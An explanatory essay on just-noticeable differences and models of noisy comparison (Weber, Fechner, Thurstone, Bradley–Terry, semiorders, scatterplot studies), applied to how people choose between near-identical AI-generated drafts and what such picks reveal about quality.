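# Just-noticeable differences and choices between near-identical AI outputs

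## What a just-noticeable difference is, and what it would mean for AI outputs

A just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest difference between two things that a person can reliably detect, such as the few extra grams that make one weight feel heavier than another. The term dates from the nineteenth century and comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how sensation relates to physical stimuli. The idea also applies to choices between AI outputs. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI system for a product description of a steel flask. The system returns four fluent drafts of about the same length, which list much the same features in slightly different words. She reads them and picks the third.

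The shopkeeper's pick is hard to interpret. The third draft may be the best, and she may have seen that it was. All four may be equally good, and she may have taken the third only because she had to choose one. Or another draft may be better in a way she missed. It matters which of these happened, because developers who train and rank AI systems collect many picks like hers and treat each one as evidence that the chosen text is better. Psychologists had the same difficulty with much simpler objects, such as weights, but unlike the shopkeeper, they could use a balance to check which one was heavier.

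### Weber's weights

In *Ueber den Tastsinn* ("On the sense of touch"), his German summary of experiments he had published in Latin in 1834, the Leipzig anatomist Ernst Heinrich Weber described placing weights on people's hands and asking which was heavier. Under the best conditions, people could tell 15 ounces from 14. They could also tell 15 drachms from 14, although a drachm is only an eighth of an ounce. He found the same with lines. People could just tell a line of 101 millimetres from one of 100, but when the lines were only about 4 millimetres long, they could easily see a difference of a fraction of a millimetre. He concluded that people perceive the relative difference rather than the absolute one.

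Gustav Fechner, Weber's former student, named this finding Weber's law and gave it its mathematical form:

JND / magnitude = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. Macmillan's *Psychophysics*, a textbook chapter, puts it at about 1/30 for weights, so a typical person can just tell 15 grams from 15.5, or 90 grams from 93. At 300 grams the JND is 10 grams, so the 3-gram difference that a person can just notice at 90 grams will mostly go unnoticed.

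Weber's own 15 and 14 ounces imply a fraction nearer 1/15, about twice the textbook figure. *The origins of money*, a study of prehistoric trade that considers how well Bronze Age people judged weights by hand, explains why both can be right. Weight has no fixed Weber fraction, because the value depends on the test, how the experimenter calculates the threshold and the range of weights. The person's condition also matters. Weber found that people discriminated much worse with the hand resting on a cushion than when they lifted the weights. Ross (1997), reviewing later work on weight, reports that cold hands raise the JND by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and that handling heavy weights beforehand can raise it for lighter ones by a factor of 2 to 6.

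A JND therefore depends on the person and the conditions as much as on the objects, and the same is presumably true for drafts. Weber found that people compared two weights best when the second followed immediately after the first, and did worse the longer the delay, which he varied from 3 seconds to more than 20. The shopkeeper's case seems especially similar, because by the time she reaches the fourth draft, her memory of the first may be a minute old.

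Weber's law is an approximation that holds over a broad middle range. For very weak stimuli the fraction rises, which Fechner attributed to something like background noise in the senses. He corrected the formula by adding a small constant n to the magnitude, so that JND / (magnitude + n) = k. If n is 5 grams and k is 1/30, the JND at 5 grams is a third of a gram, twice what the simple law predicts, while at 300 grams the correction is negligible. Algom (2021), in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, cites measurements in which the fraction also drifted for strong stimuli. For loudness, the JND grows a little more slowly than the sound's intensity (roughly as intensity to the power 0.8 or 0.9, where Weber's law requires 1), so people tell loud sounds apart slightly better than the law predicts. Psychologists call this the "near miss" to Weber's law.

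### From thresholds to a scale of sensation

Weber's law relates the magnitude of a stimulus to its JND, both physical quantities in the same unit. The only psychological ingredient is the observer's report that two stimuli differ, so the law does not measure sensation. Weber could put sensations in order by the stimuli that caused them. According to *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, Fechner wanted to quantify sensations, and for that he needed a unit of sensation.

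In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), Fechner treated every JND as an equal step in sensation, so the strength of a sensation is the number of steps it takes to reach it. With a Weber fraction of 1/30, the first weight that feels heavier than 30 grams is 31 grams, the next is about 32, and it takes about 21 steps to reach 60 grams. Going from 60 to 120 grams takes another 21 steps, though the difference in weight is twice as large. Each doubling of the weight adds the same number of steps, as a logarithm does, so Fechner's law states that sensation grows in proportion to the logarithm of the stimulus.

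Fechner's favourite illustration came from astronomy. Observers had long sorted stars by eye into magnitude classes, spaced so that each class looked fainter than the last by the same amount. When astronomers later measured the light with instruments, they found roughly equal ratios of brightness between the classes, as Fechner pointed out in *My own viewpoint on mental measurement (1887)*.

The weak point is the assumption that all JNDs feel equally large, which Weber's law does not support. The smallest noticeable step at 30 grams might feel bigger or smaller than the one at 3 kilograms, and the law would still hold. Dzhafarov and Colonius, who admire Fechner's theory, acknowledge that critics have accused him since 1860 of confusion about JNDs and of faulty mathematics. Algom argues that Weber's and Fechner's laws are logically independent, so either could be true if the other were false,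 and that the phrase "Weber–Fechner law" should be dropped. Fechner later insisted that measurement did not depend on Weber's law. He wrote in 1887 that where the law failed, one should discard it and use whatever relation experiments revealed.

That concession is useful for texts, because essay quality has no physical magnitude and Weber's law can't be applied without one. Counting JNDs might still work, since one draft could in principle be described as two JNDs better than another without a physical unit of quality. But the method requires a series of drafts already in the right order. Fechner could always get the order of his stimuli from an instrument, and no such instrument exists for the quality of drafts.

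Some features of a text do have magnitudes, such as the number of errors in it. Algom holds that Weber's law applies to judgements of number made at a glance, and a reader's impression of how many errors a long report contained is a judgement of that kind. It would then be easier to tell a report with two errors from one with four than a report with twenty from one with twenty-two. This is a conjecture, since the evidence behind it comes from much simpler displays.

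### A point on a smooth curve

A person comparing the same two weights on different occasions will not always give the same answer, and will sometimes respond the same way to different weights. A single trial therefore cannot reveal a threshold, so experimenters repeat the comparison many times and count the answers.

The usual procedure is a forced choice. The experimenter presents a 90-gram weight and a slightly heavier one in random order, and the person must say which is heavier, without the option of answering "no difference". If people could answer "no difference", a cautious person would do so often and a bold person rarely, so their measured thresholds would differ even if they were equally sensitive to weight. Order also matters, because the second of two weights usually feels heavier than the first. In her earlier experiments, Ross found that this and similar constant errors ranged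 from 1% to 7% of the standard weight, and the upper end of that range is larger than the textbook JND. Experimenters therefore present each pair in both orders equally often.

Someone who feels no difference and guesses will be right half the time, so the chance level for two options is 50% (for four drafts, one of them best, it would be 25%). As the difference grows, the share of correct picks rises from 50% towards 100% along a curve called the psychometric function. The table gives an invented but typical example for a standard of 90 grams and a JND of 3 grams. It assumes that the person's errors follow a bell-shaped distribution, an assumption that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's model of comparison.

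| Extra weight | Share of correct picks |
|---|---|
| 0 g | 50% |
| 1 g | 59% |
| 2 g | 67% |
| 3 g | 75% |
| 4 g | 82% |
| 6 g | 91% |
| 9 g | 98% |

The 3-gram JND is a conventional cutoff, the difference at which a person picks correctly 75% of the time, halfway between guessing (50%) and perfect accuracy (100%). Some papers, including *The origins of money*, instead define the JND as the difference that people notice on 50% of trials. The two definitions roughly agree if we assume that people either notice the difference or guess. Someone who notices it on half the trials and guesses on the rest will get half of the guesses right, for a total of 75%.

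Any other point on the curve could serve as the threshold, as long as everyone knows which one it is. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* defines the threshold as the difference that leads to a correct choice with probability p, for any chosen p. For the person in the table, a 60% threshold would be about 1.1 grams and a 90% threshold about 5.7 grams.

A difference below the JND can therefore still have an effect. In the 1880s the philosopher Charles Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow tested how well people could tell weights apart, with the order randomised and hidden from the subjects. They concluded that the curve was continuous, with no threshold below which a difference went entirely undetected. With an extra weight of 1 gram, the person in the table is right 59% of the time, so one pick is only slightly better than a guess. A thousand picks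 would give about 590 correct answers, where guessing would give about 500, and a gap that large is very unlikely to come from luck. The shopkeeper makes only one pick, but a developer who collects thousands can detect the difference, at least if the noise is random and does not lean the same way every time.

### Telling apart and telling better

People who call two drafts "indistinguishable" may be referring to difference detection, the ability to tell that two outputs are not the same, or to quality discrimination, the ability to tell which is better. With weights, the two abilities usually go together, because otherwise identical weights can differ only in how heavy they are. Texts can differ in many ways that don't affect their quality, so a reader may be able to tell two drafts apart without being able to tell which is better.

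Suppose that one draft for the flask reads "Keeps tea hot for twelve hours. Weighs 300 grams. Fits a cup holder." Another reads "At just 300 grams, this flask slips into your cup holder and keeps your tea hot for twelve hours." Anyone can see that the drafts differ, but they make the same claims, and unless the shop has a house style, neither may be better. Readers might still split 70 to 30 between them, since some people like short sentences, but there is no right answer.

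Two drafts might be identical except that one ends "The lid is dishwasher-safe" and the other "The body is dishwasher-safe". If a dishwasher would ruin the body's vacuum seal, the second draft is false, and customers who act on it will destroy their flasks. Someone reading four drafts in a row could easily miss that one-word difference.

This failure differs from failing to feel half a gram. Algom remarks that Weber's law does not apply to written numbers, since any child can tell 3 from 4 without error and there is no smaller step between whole numbers to test. Likewise, nobody who looks at both "lid" and "body" will confuse them. The reader may not look, or may look and not know what a dishwasher does to a vacuum seal. Reading more closely would let her notice the difference, but she would still need to know about flasks to choose the right draft.

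Studies of real texts support the distinction between noticing a difference and having a preference, though they measure something slightly different. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators judged whether texts came from a person or a large language model (LLM). Across 16 datasets in 9 languages, they were right 87.6% of the time on average, so they could evidently see differences between the two. But they did not always prefer the human text, particularly when they could not clearly tell its source. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared human scientific writing with versions that an LLM had tried to improve. Readers often preferred the LLM's version, especially for clarity and excitement, but they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases and had no clear preference for a considerable number of texts. Most readers noticed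 differences in sentence length, punctuation and the use of bullet points, and used them to guess which version was the LLM's, though without much certainty or accuracy.

A result of "no clear preference" is hard to interpret, because the two versions may have been equally good, or one may have been better in a way that readers missed. The preference scale in that study also included a zero for no preference, and a forced choice might have revealed weak leanings that were recorded as zero. More picks of the same type could not settle the matter, because if "better" means "the one that people picked", people cannot be wrong. Settling it requires a separate measure of the quality gap, meaning the difference in quality between two outputs by a standard that does not depend on the picks under study. Weber could measure the difference between weights with a balance. For the dishwasher claim, the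 manufacturer's specification would do. For the persuasiveness of a description, one might use sales, and for an essay perhaps a panel of examiners, although their judgments are noisy too.

Weber could vary the weight of his objects while holding everything else constant, but even judgements of weight can be affected by other properties. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, and Ross reports that this illusion can change apparent weight by a factor of up to 1.4. Two drafts from an AI system may differ at once in length, tone, order and accuracy, and readers may well let polish in one respect affect their judgement of another. How close must two AI outputs be before people's choices between them approach chance, and can anyone measure that closeness when the outputs vary in so many ways at once?

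## Models of a noisy comparison and what they predict

As two drafts get closer in quality, a reader's picks gradually become less reliable. Calculating how unreliable they are for a given difference in quality takes a model of how people compare things, and most later work builds on the one in Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that no instrument registers, such as the excellence of handwriting, children's drawings and English compositions. People judge handwriting inconsistently, as they do weights, and a teacher who compares the same two samples ten times may prefer one of them only seven times. Thurstone argued that thresholds exist only because of this inconsistency. A teacher whose impressions never varied would pick the better sample every time, however slight its advantage.

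### From noise to a share of correct picks

Suppose the shopkeeper could read one flask description many times, always as if it were new to her. Her impressions of its quality would vary around a typical value. Thurstone defined his scale of quality so that a single reader's impressions of one description form a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve is the perceptual noise, σ.

Now give her two drafts, A and B, where A is better by a quality gap Δ. On any one occasion her impression of each draft is its typical value plus a random error, and she picks whichever impression is higher. The difference between the two impressions averages Δ. Its random part is one error minus another, and when two errors are independent their variances add, so the variance of the difference is σ² + σ² = 2σ² and its standard deviation is σ√2, or about 1.41σ. She picks the wrong draft only when the noise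 drags the difference below zero. This gives the share of correct picks:

P(pick the better) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its middle, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. If the gap is half the noise (Δ = 0.5σ), then Δ / (σ√2) is 0.35 and the shopkeeper is right 64% of the time.

| Quality gap Δ | Share of correct picks |
|---|---|
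| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1σ | 53% |
| 0.18σ | 55% |
| 0.36σ | 60% |
| 0.5σ | 64% |
| 0.95σ | 75% |
| 2σ | 92% |
| 3σ | 98% |

The JND is 0.95σ, so a "just noticeable" difference is about as large as the usual variation in a person's impression of a single draft. As with weights, the curve has no break at that point, so someone has to decide what counts as "close to random." A developer who accepts 55% as close to random will ignore gaps up to 0.18σ. One who includes every near-tie, with a preference margin of up to 0.10 (a 60–40 split), will ignore gaps up to 0.36σ. One who ignores everything below the JND will ignore gaps up to 0.95σ, about five times the first limit.

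The shopkeeper doesn't know the gap between her drafts, so she needs to know how often she will pick the better one across all the pairs the AI system might give her. If the quality of the system's drafts follows a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the chance that she picks the better of two drafts is 1/2 + arctan(τ/σ)/π. If drafts differ from each other as much as her impressions of one draft differ from day to day (τ = σ), she picks the better one 75% of the time. If they differ a quarter as much, she picks it 58% of the time, and at a tenth as much, 53%. Four drafts written by one system from one prompt probably fall towards the low end of that range, though only measurement could confirm it. Having more drafts to choose from doesn't help her much either. If one of four drafts is better than the other three by 0.1σ, she will pick it about 28% of the time, compared with 25% if she guessed.

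### Running the formula backwards

Thurstone mostly used his law in the opposite direction. He had no independent measure of how much better one handwriting sample was than another, so he estimated the gap from the share of people who preferred it. If 76% of picks go to draft A, the formula puts A one σ above B. Doing this for every pair in a set places all the drafts on one scale, measured in units of σ.

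The calculation doesn't use a physical magnitude, so it can be applied to essays, unlike Weber's and Fechner's laws. Thurstone acknowledged in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that no objective standard determines whether a single judgement on such a scale is correct. The shares are "merely proportions of similar judgments". A scale built this way records what people tend to prefer, so the draft that falsely calls the flask's body dishwasher-safe will score as well as the true one if nobody notices the word.

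The scale can still be inconsistent across pairs. If draft A beats draft B in 64% of picks and B beats C in 64%, each gap is 0.5σ, so the gap between A and C should be 1σ and A should beat C 76% of the time. If people prefer A to C only 60% of the time, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong for these drafts. Thurstone judged the validity of his scales by this kind of agreement among all the pairs.

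Small gaps are also easier to measure from picks than large ones. When the share rises from 55% to 56%, the estimated gap grows by about 0.04σ. When it rises from 98% to 99%, the estimate grows by about 0.4σ, so a few careless answers can change it a lot. Thurstone therefore gave extreme shares less weight. Picks between pairs with small gaps are the least useful to the shopkeeper but the most useful for building the scale, provided there are enough of them.

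The assumption that every text has the same noise deserves more suspicion. Thurstone recommended the equal-noise version of his model only for "rather coarse scaling", since people's impressions of an ambiguous specimen vary more. Judgments of a plan whose merits depend on facts the reader can't check are likely to be noisier than judgments of a product description.

The other assumption is that a crowd behaves like one person. Thurstone derived the law for a single observer who judges each pair many times, then extended it to many judges who each see a pair once. He thought this was safe as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens. With AI text, such splits are likely. Suppose half the customers love short sentences and half hate them, so they divide 50–50 between a clipped draft and a flowing one. The formula gives a gap of zero,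 as it would for two copies of the same draft, even though every customer has a firm preference and would make the same choice again. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) observes that economists usually attribute such a split to differences in taste between people, while psychologists attribute it to inconsistency within one person. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two explanations.

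### The logistic version

Many people who rank things from pairwise picks use a slightly different curve, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry set out in 1952. If s_A and s_B are the scores of the two options, the Bradley–Terry model is

P(pick A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If we write w for e^s, the probability that A wins becomes w_A / (w_A + w_B), so the odds that A wins are the ratio of the two "strengths". We can calculate these odds without a table of the normal distribution. One JND corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, two JNDs to 9 to 1 and three to 27 to 1.

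| Gap, in JNDs | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 96.4% |

If both curves pass through 75% at the same gap, they are never more than about 1.5 percentage points apart, and below the JND they differ by at most 0.2 points. Telling the curves apart below the JND would take something like 200,000 picks on the same pair, so for near-identical outputs the choice of curve is a matter of convenience. A more serious problem is that both models, in these simple forms, assume a pick depends only on the gap between two scores and not on what the two texts are like.

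### Similar options can be easier to compare

He and Natenzon reproduce an experiment from 1969 that contradicts this assumption. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. Two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and people chose each half the time when comparing the two. A third was slightly larger than both. People correctly chose it 85% of the time when they compared it with the rectangle closer to it in shape, and 67% of the time when they compared it with the other. The gap in area was the same in both comparisons, so a model that uses only the gap would predict the same accuracy for both.

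Thurstone's full law can accommodate the result because it includes a term that his simplest version drops, for the correlation ρ between the errors in a person's impressions of two options. The variance of the difference between the impressions is 2σ² − 2ρσ², so a positive correlation reduces the noise on the comparison from σ√2 to σ√(2(1 − ρ)). Errors that the person makes in the same way about both options cancel out when she compares them.

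The table shows the effect for a gap of 0.3σ, which is well below the JND when the noise is independent.

| Correlation ρ | Noise on the difference | Correct picks at Δ = 0.3σ | JND for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41σ | 58% | 0.95σ |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ | 62% | 0.67σ |
| 0.9 | 0.45σ | 75% | 0.30σ |

Calculated from Tversky and Russo's figures, the noise on the comparison was about 2.4 times as large for the dissimilar rectangles as for the similar ones. If the errors for the dissimilar pair were independent, the errors for the similar pair had a correlation of about 0.8, so the values in the table are plausible.

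When two flask descriptions differ in only one sentence, any bias the shopkeeper has about the shared text, such as overrating the opening or being tired of the word "sleek", affects both drafts equally and cancels out. Only her uncertainty about the differing sentence remains. If she compares two drafts with nothing in common, her errors about every sentence of both affect her choice. For the same gap in quality, the nearly identical pair can be much easier to choose between. A high embedding similarity (a score of how close two texts are in meaning, computed from their representations in a language model) therefore does not by itself show that a choice between two texts is random.

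There are two complications. Unlike someone comparing two rectangles, the shopkeeper has to find the difference before she can judge it. In a long text she may miss it, in which case she is guessing and the correlation doesn't help her. Similar drafts also tend to have smaller quality gaps, because they differ in fewer places. In the simplest case, the smaller noise exactly offsets the smaller gap. Suppose each sentence independently adds a little quality and a little noise. If two drafts share three-quarters of their sentences, the typical gap and the noise are both half what they would be if the drafts shared none. The reader is then right equally often in both cases, but less is at stake with the similar pair. Real readers will depart from this model, but there is no general reason why similarity alone should push picks towards chance.

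Thurstone doubted that the correlation mattered much for complex specimens. A judge in a generous mood will overrate both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast lowers it, because one unusually fine specimen makes the other look worse. He expected contrast to be weak for things like handwriting and close to nothing when specimens are nearly equal, and he set the correlation to zero to keep the equations manageable. But a generous mood affects the ratings of any two specimens, whether or not they are similar. He did not consider errors that arise from content two specimens share, and near-identical AI drafts consist mostly of shared content.

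The same pattern can arise in choices that don't depend on perception, as in an example that He and Natenzon trace to Leonard Savage and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child still can't decide between it and the pony, but would immediately choose it over the first bicycle. If only the options' scores mattered, a bell that settled the choice between the bicycles would also settle the choice between the second bicycle and the pony.

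In 1976 Halff proposed, in psychology, a general model that allows for such cases. Economists, who have since taken it up, know it as moderate utility:

P(pick A) = F((u_A − u_B) / d(A, B))

Here u is the value of each option, d measures how different the options are, and F is an increasing function such as Φ. For a given gap in value, a larger d moves the choice probabilities closer to 50%. Thurstone's law with correlated noise is a special case, in which d is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference.

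He and Natenzon proved that the model has one testable consequence, which they call moderate transitivity. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C more than 60% of the time. Models that use only the gap in scores predict that A beats C at least 80% of the time, but data often violate this stronger rule. Their examples include female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. One call beat a second in 63% of trials, and the second beat a third in 84%. The first beat the third in 69%, which satisfies the moderate rule but not the stronger one. Thurstone's simplest version would have predicted about 91%.

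The measure d must also behave like a distance. According to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), if A is easy to compare with B, and B with C, then A and C cannot be arbitrarily hard to compare, because their difficulty is at most the sum of the other two. For example, if two successive edits each leave 0.45σ of noise between a draft and the next version, the noise between the original and the final version is at most 0.9σ, which is still less than for two unrelated drafts.

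Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, tested a version of this model in which the difficulty comes from trade-offs. One of their examples involves three phone plans:

- Plan X costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte.
- Plan X′ costs $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte.
- Plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte.

For someone who uses a little over 11 gigabytes a month, X and X′ both come to about $50, and both save about $11 compared with Y. But almost anyone can see that X is better than Y, since it costs five cents more and then a dollar less per gigabyte. Comparing X′ with Y takes arithmetic and a guess about one's usage.

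Shubatt and Yang collected large numbers of choices between pairs of goods, lotteries and dated payments. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently in problems with the highest trade-off complexity than in those with the lowest. They were also slower, less sure of themselves and more often wrong. Near-equal values and differences in taste would also produce inconsistency, but Shubatt and Yang found that neither could fully explain the pattern. For the goods, the experimenters had assigned each option a value in advance, so they could identify wrong choices without relying on what people picked. This is better evidence than most preference data provide. However, the options had a few numerical features, while a text has no list of features on which one draft can plainly dominate another.

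Their model also applies to the shopkeeper's menu of four drafts. Difficulty in comparing two options adds noise but no bias, whereas with more options it can systematically favour one. Suppose one draft is warm and chatty, another is terse, and a third is a clumsier version of the chatty one. The shopkeeper can't easily weigh chatty against terse, but she can see that the good chatty draft beats the clumsy one, which is some evidence that it is good. Her picks will lean towards it, even though the clumsy draft doesn't change the merits of the other two. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. An AI system that returns several near-copies among its drafts could produce it by accident.

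Under all these models, a researcher cannot tell from picks alone how much of a result is due to the gap and how much to the correlation. A 75% preference for one draft is consistent with a gap of 0.95σ if the noise is independent, or 0.3σ if the correlation is 0.9. Thurstone saw that if every pair has its own correlation, each new pair adds an unknown, so the equations can never be solved. Assuming one correlation for the whole set makes them solvable with as few as five specimens, but it rules out the effect at issue, in which similar pairs have higher correlations than dissimilar ones. The researcher therefore needs information besides the picks, either a measure of similarity, as Shubatt and Yang used, or an independent measure of the gap.

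### Indifference along a chain

Economic theory traditionally assumed that if someone is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, she is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956) pointed out in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* that this requires people to detect every difference, however small, which they can't.

Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, describes Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. The drinker won't care which of any two neighbouring cups he gets. If indifference carried over from each pair to the next, he wouldn't care whether he got the first cup or the last, but he prefers the first.

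Luce's remedy was a type of ordering called a semiorder, in which a person prefers one option to another only if it is better by more than a threshold, t:

prefer A to B if u(A) > u(B) + t

Suppose the drinker's threshold is half a cube, or 50 cups. He is indifferent between cups 1 and 51, and between cups 51 and 101, but he prefers cup 1 to cup 101. His indifference is not transitive, but his preferences still follow rules. For example, if he prefers cup 1 to cup 61 and cup 61 to cup 121, then for any other cup, either he prefers cup 1 to it or he prefers it to cup 121, because no cup is within 50 of both. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, any preferences that obey a short list of such rules can be described by a single scale and a fixed threshold.

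A semiorder treats the JND as a sharp threshold, below which Luce's drinker has no preference at all. Peirce and Jastrow's experiments with weights showed that real people do slightly better than chance even when a difference is tiny. Both approaches predict that differences too small to notice reliably can add up to one that people do notice. If the noise is independent and each of 21 drafts is 0.1σ better than the one before, readers comparing neighbours pick the better draft 53% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. For drafts five steps apart the share is 64%, and for drafts ten steps apart it is 76%, just above the JND. The first and last drafts are 2σ apart, and readers pick the better one 92% of the time.

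This makes it hard to sort outputs into groups of equals. Suppose two drafts count as tied when readers tell them apart no more than 55% of the time. The first draft in the chain ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first and third are 0.2σ apart and readers tell them apart 56% of the time. A tie therefore applies only to the two drafts compared, and grouping drafts by chaining ties together would eventually put the best in the same group as the worst.

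If each draft is an edit of the one before, the noise will be correlated and the differences between successive drafts will be somewhat easier to see. At a correlation of 0.9, readers comparing neighbouring drafts are right 59% of the time. That is still a weak check, so an editor who only compares each new version with the last one could let a text drift a long way.

### Why a Weber fraction needs a zero

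Whether Weber's law holds for the quality scores that Thurstone's method gives essays would depend on an arbitrary choice, which is where to put the scale's zero. The test would divide the JND at each level of quality by the score at that level and check whether the fraction stays constant.

The Weber fraction on such a scale depends on where the zero is set, which is arbitrary. If a draft scores 2 on a scale in units of σ and the JND is 0.95, the Weber fraction is nearly a half. Adding 10 to every score lowers the fraction to 8% but changes no prediction about any pick, because the formula uses only differences between scores. Thurstone set the zero of his scales by giving one specimen, which could be any of them, a score of zero. Temperature in Celsius has the same limitation. A day at 20 degrees is not twice as warm as one at 10, and in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50.

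The choice of zero can even determine whether Weber's law appears to hold. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, whose noise is 1, 1.5 and 2.25, measured in units of A's noise. B is better than A by 1, and C is better than B by 1.5. The law of comparative judgment predicts that the better specimen is picked 71% of the time in both comparisons, so differences that people notice equally often need not be equal in size, contrary to Fechner's assumption. If the specimens are scored 0, 1 and 2.5, the noise isn't proportional to the score, since A has a score of zero but noise of 1. If 2 is added to each score, the noise is exactly half the score every time. Both sets of scores fit the same picks. The data do support the weaker claim that noise grows as quality rises. Luce's theory can express this without a zero, because it lets the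 just-noticeable change in utility vary with the level of utility.

Bradley–Terry strengths have a zero, because they are always positive and only their ratios matter, and on that scale Weber's law always holds. Since a JND means odds of 3 to 1, a just-noticeably better draft always has three times the strength, which gives a Weber fraction of 2. The fraction is the same for essays, chess players and brands of coffee, so it contains no information about any of them.

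With equal and independent noise, the JND is 0.95σ for any kind of text and any group of readers, so the figure is informative only if σ is expressed in units that mean something outside the experiment. If a reader's impressions of an essay have a standard deviation equivalent to four marks out of a hundred on a scale set by examiners, her JND is 3.8 marks. A less careful reader with a σ of ten marks has a JND of 9.5 marks.

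Quantities such as length or the number of errors do have a natural zero, so it is meaningful to say that 22 errors is 10% more than 20. Researchers could measure a Weber fraction for how well readers notice errors. But errors are only one ingredient of quality, and a reader who prefers the livelier of two drafts despite its extra typo hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

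## Measured thresholds for images and charts

Psychologists have measured JNDs for objects much more complex than a weight, including charts and photographs. The best understood of these is the scatterplot, a chart in which each dot shows two measurements of one case, such as a person's height and weight. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the dots follow a straight line. It is 0 for a shapeless cloud and 1 for dots that lie exactly on a rising line. A computer can draw a scatterplot with any correlation the experimenter wants, so when people judge which of two plots has the higher correlation, there is always a right answer.

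### Correlation in a scatterplot

Rensink and Baldridge (2010), in *The Perception of Correlation in Scatterplots*, showed 20 observers two scatterplots side by side and asked which was more highly correlated. The two correlations differed by 0.1 at first. After each correct answer the computer reduced the difference by 0.01, and after each wrong answer it increased it by 0.03. Three right answers cancel out one wrong answer, so this procedure, called a staircase, settles at the difference the person judges correctly 75% of the time, which is the JND. A run ended once the answers had stabilised, or after 50 comparisons. About a quarter of the runs (97 of 380) reached 50 without stabilising.

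The computer drew new dots at the chosen correlations for every comparison, so observers had to judge correlation in general and could not learn to recognize particular plots. They took 1.6 seconds per comparison on average.

The JND shrank steadily as the correlation rose. Rensink and Baldridge described it with the formula

JND = k (1/b − r)

where k = 0.24 and b = 0.907, which makes 1/b about 1.10. In this formula r is the midpoint between the two correlations. They used the midpoint because JNDs measured upwards from a given correlation differed reliably from those measured downwards, and the midpoint removed the discrepancy. Two plots with correlations around 0.3 had to differ by about 0.19 before observers reached 75%, while around 0.9 a difference of 0.05 was enough.

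This is a form of Weber's law in which the JND is always 24% of the distance between the correlation r and 1.10, rather than a fraction of r itself. For simple properties such as length or brightness, the Weber fraction is usually between 2% and 8%, so people judge correlation several times less finely. The zero point of 1.10 is a fitted value just above the highest possible correlation, and nothing in the plots marks it.

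The experiment also tested Fechner's assumption that all JNDs feel equally large. The same observers adjusted a third plot until its correlation looked halfway between those of two reference plots with r = 0 and r = 1. On average, they placed the halfway point at about 0.74. By the formula, there are about ten JNDs between 0 and 1, and the fifth ends at about 0.77. Adding up JNDs therefore gave nearly the same scale as asking people directly. The evidence for his assumption is moderate, because two other curves fitted the averaged judgements about as well, though one of them fitted individual observers much worse.

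Rensink and Baldridge argued that methods designed for brightness could also be used for scatterplots. A scatterplot may be complex, they argued, but the quantity it conveys is simple, and almost anyone can see correlation after a little training.

### The same data in a different chart

The JND for correlation also depends heavily on how the chart presents the data. Harrison, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Ranking Visualizations of Correlation Using Weber’s Law*, first repeated the scatterplot experiment with 88 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The results were similar to the laboratory results, with slightly smaller JNDs. They then recruited 1,687 people to compare positive and negative correlations of strength 0.3 to 0.8 in nine kinds of chart, with each person seeing only one kind.

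The table gives JNDs calculated from some of their fitted lines. A parallel coordinates chart draws each case as a line between two vertical axes. The lines cross in the middle when the correlation is negative and run side by side when it is positive.

| Chart and direction of correlation | JND at strength 0.3 | JND at strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot, positive | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Parallel coordinates, negative | 0.12 | 0.05 |
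| Stacked bars, negative | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Parallel coordinates, positive | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Line chart, positive | 0.36 | 0.20 |

At a strength of 0.8, people needed a difference about six times as large with the line chart as with the scatterplot. All the charts showed the same type of data, with 100 points each. Layout may similarly affect readers of AI drafts, and a factual difference that is obvious in a table could be easy to miss in the middle of a paragraph.

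A staircase produces a JND even for a participant who can't see the difference and guesses every time, and that number might be mistaken for a real but poor threshold. Harrison and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs by such a participant and got a JND of 0.45. They left six of the 18 combinations of chart and direction out of their ranking because more than a fifth of the measured JNDs in each were at or beyond that limit.

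Within the remaining combinations, a straight line described the shrinking JND well, as Weber's law predicts. Kay and Heer (2015), in *Beyond Weber's Law*, objected that these lines were fitted only to group averages. The best line explained 98% of the variation among a few averages, which left out the differences between people. When Kay and Heer fitted the individual results from the same data, a model in which the JND shrinks by a constant percentage with each equal rise in correlation did better than one in which it shrinks by a constant amount. The two models disagree most at very low and very high correlations, which Harrison and colleagues had not tested. The JND does fall regularly as correlation rises, but Weber's law may only approximate how it falls.

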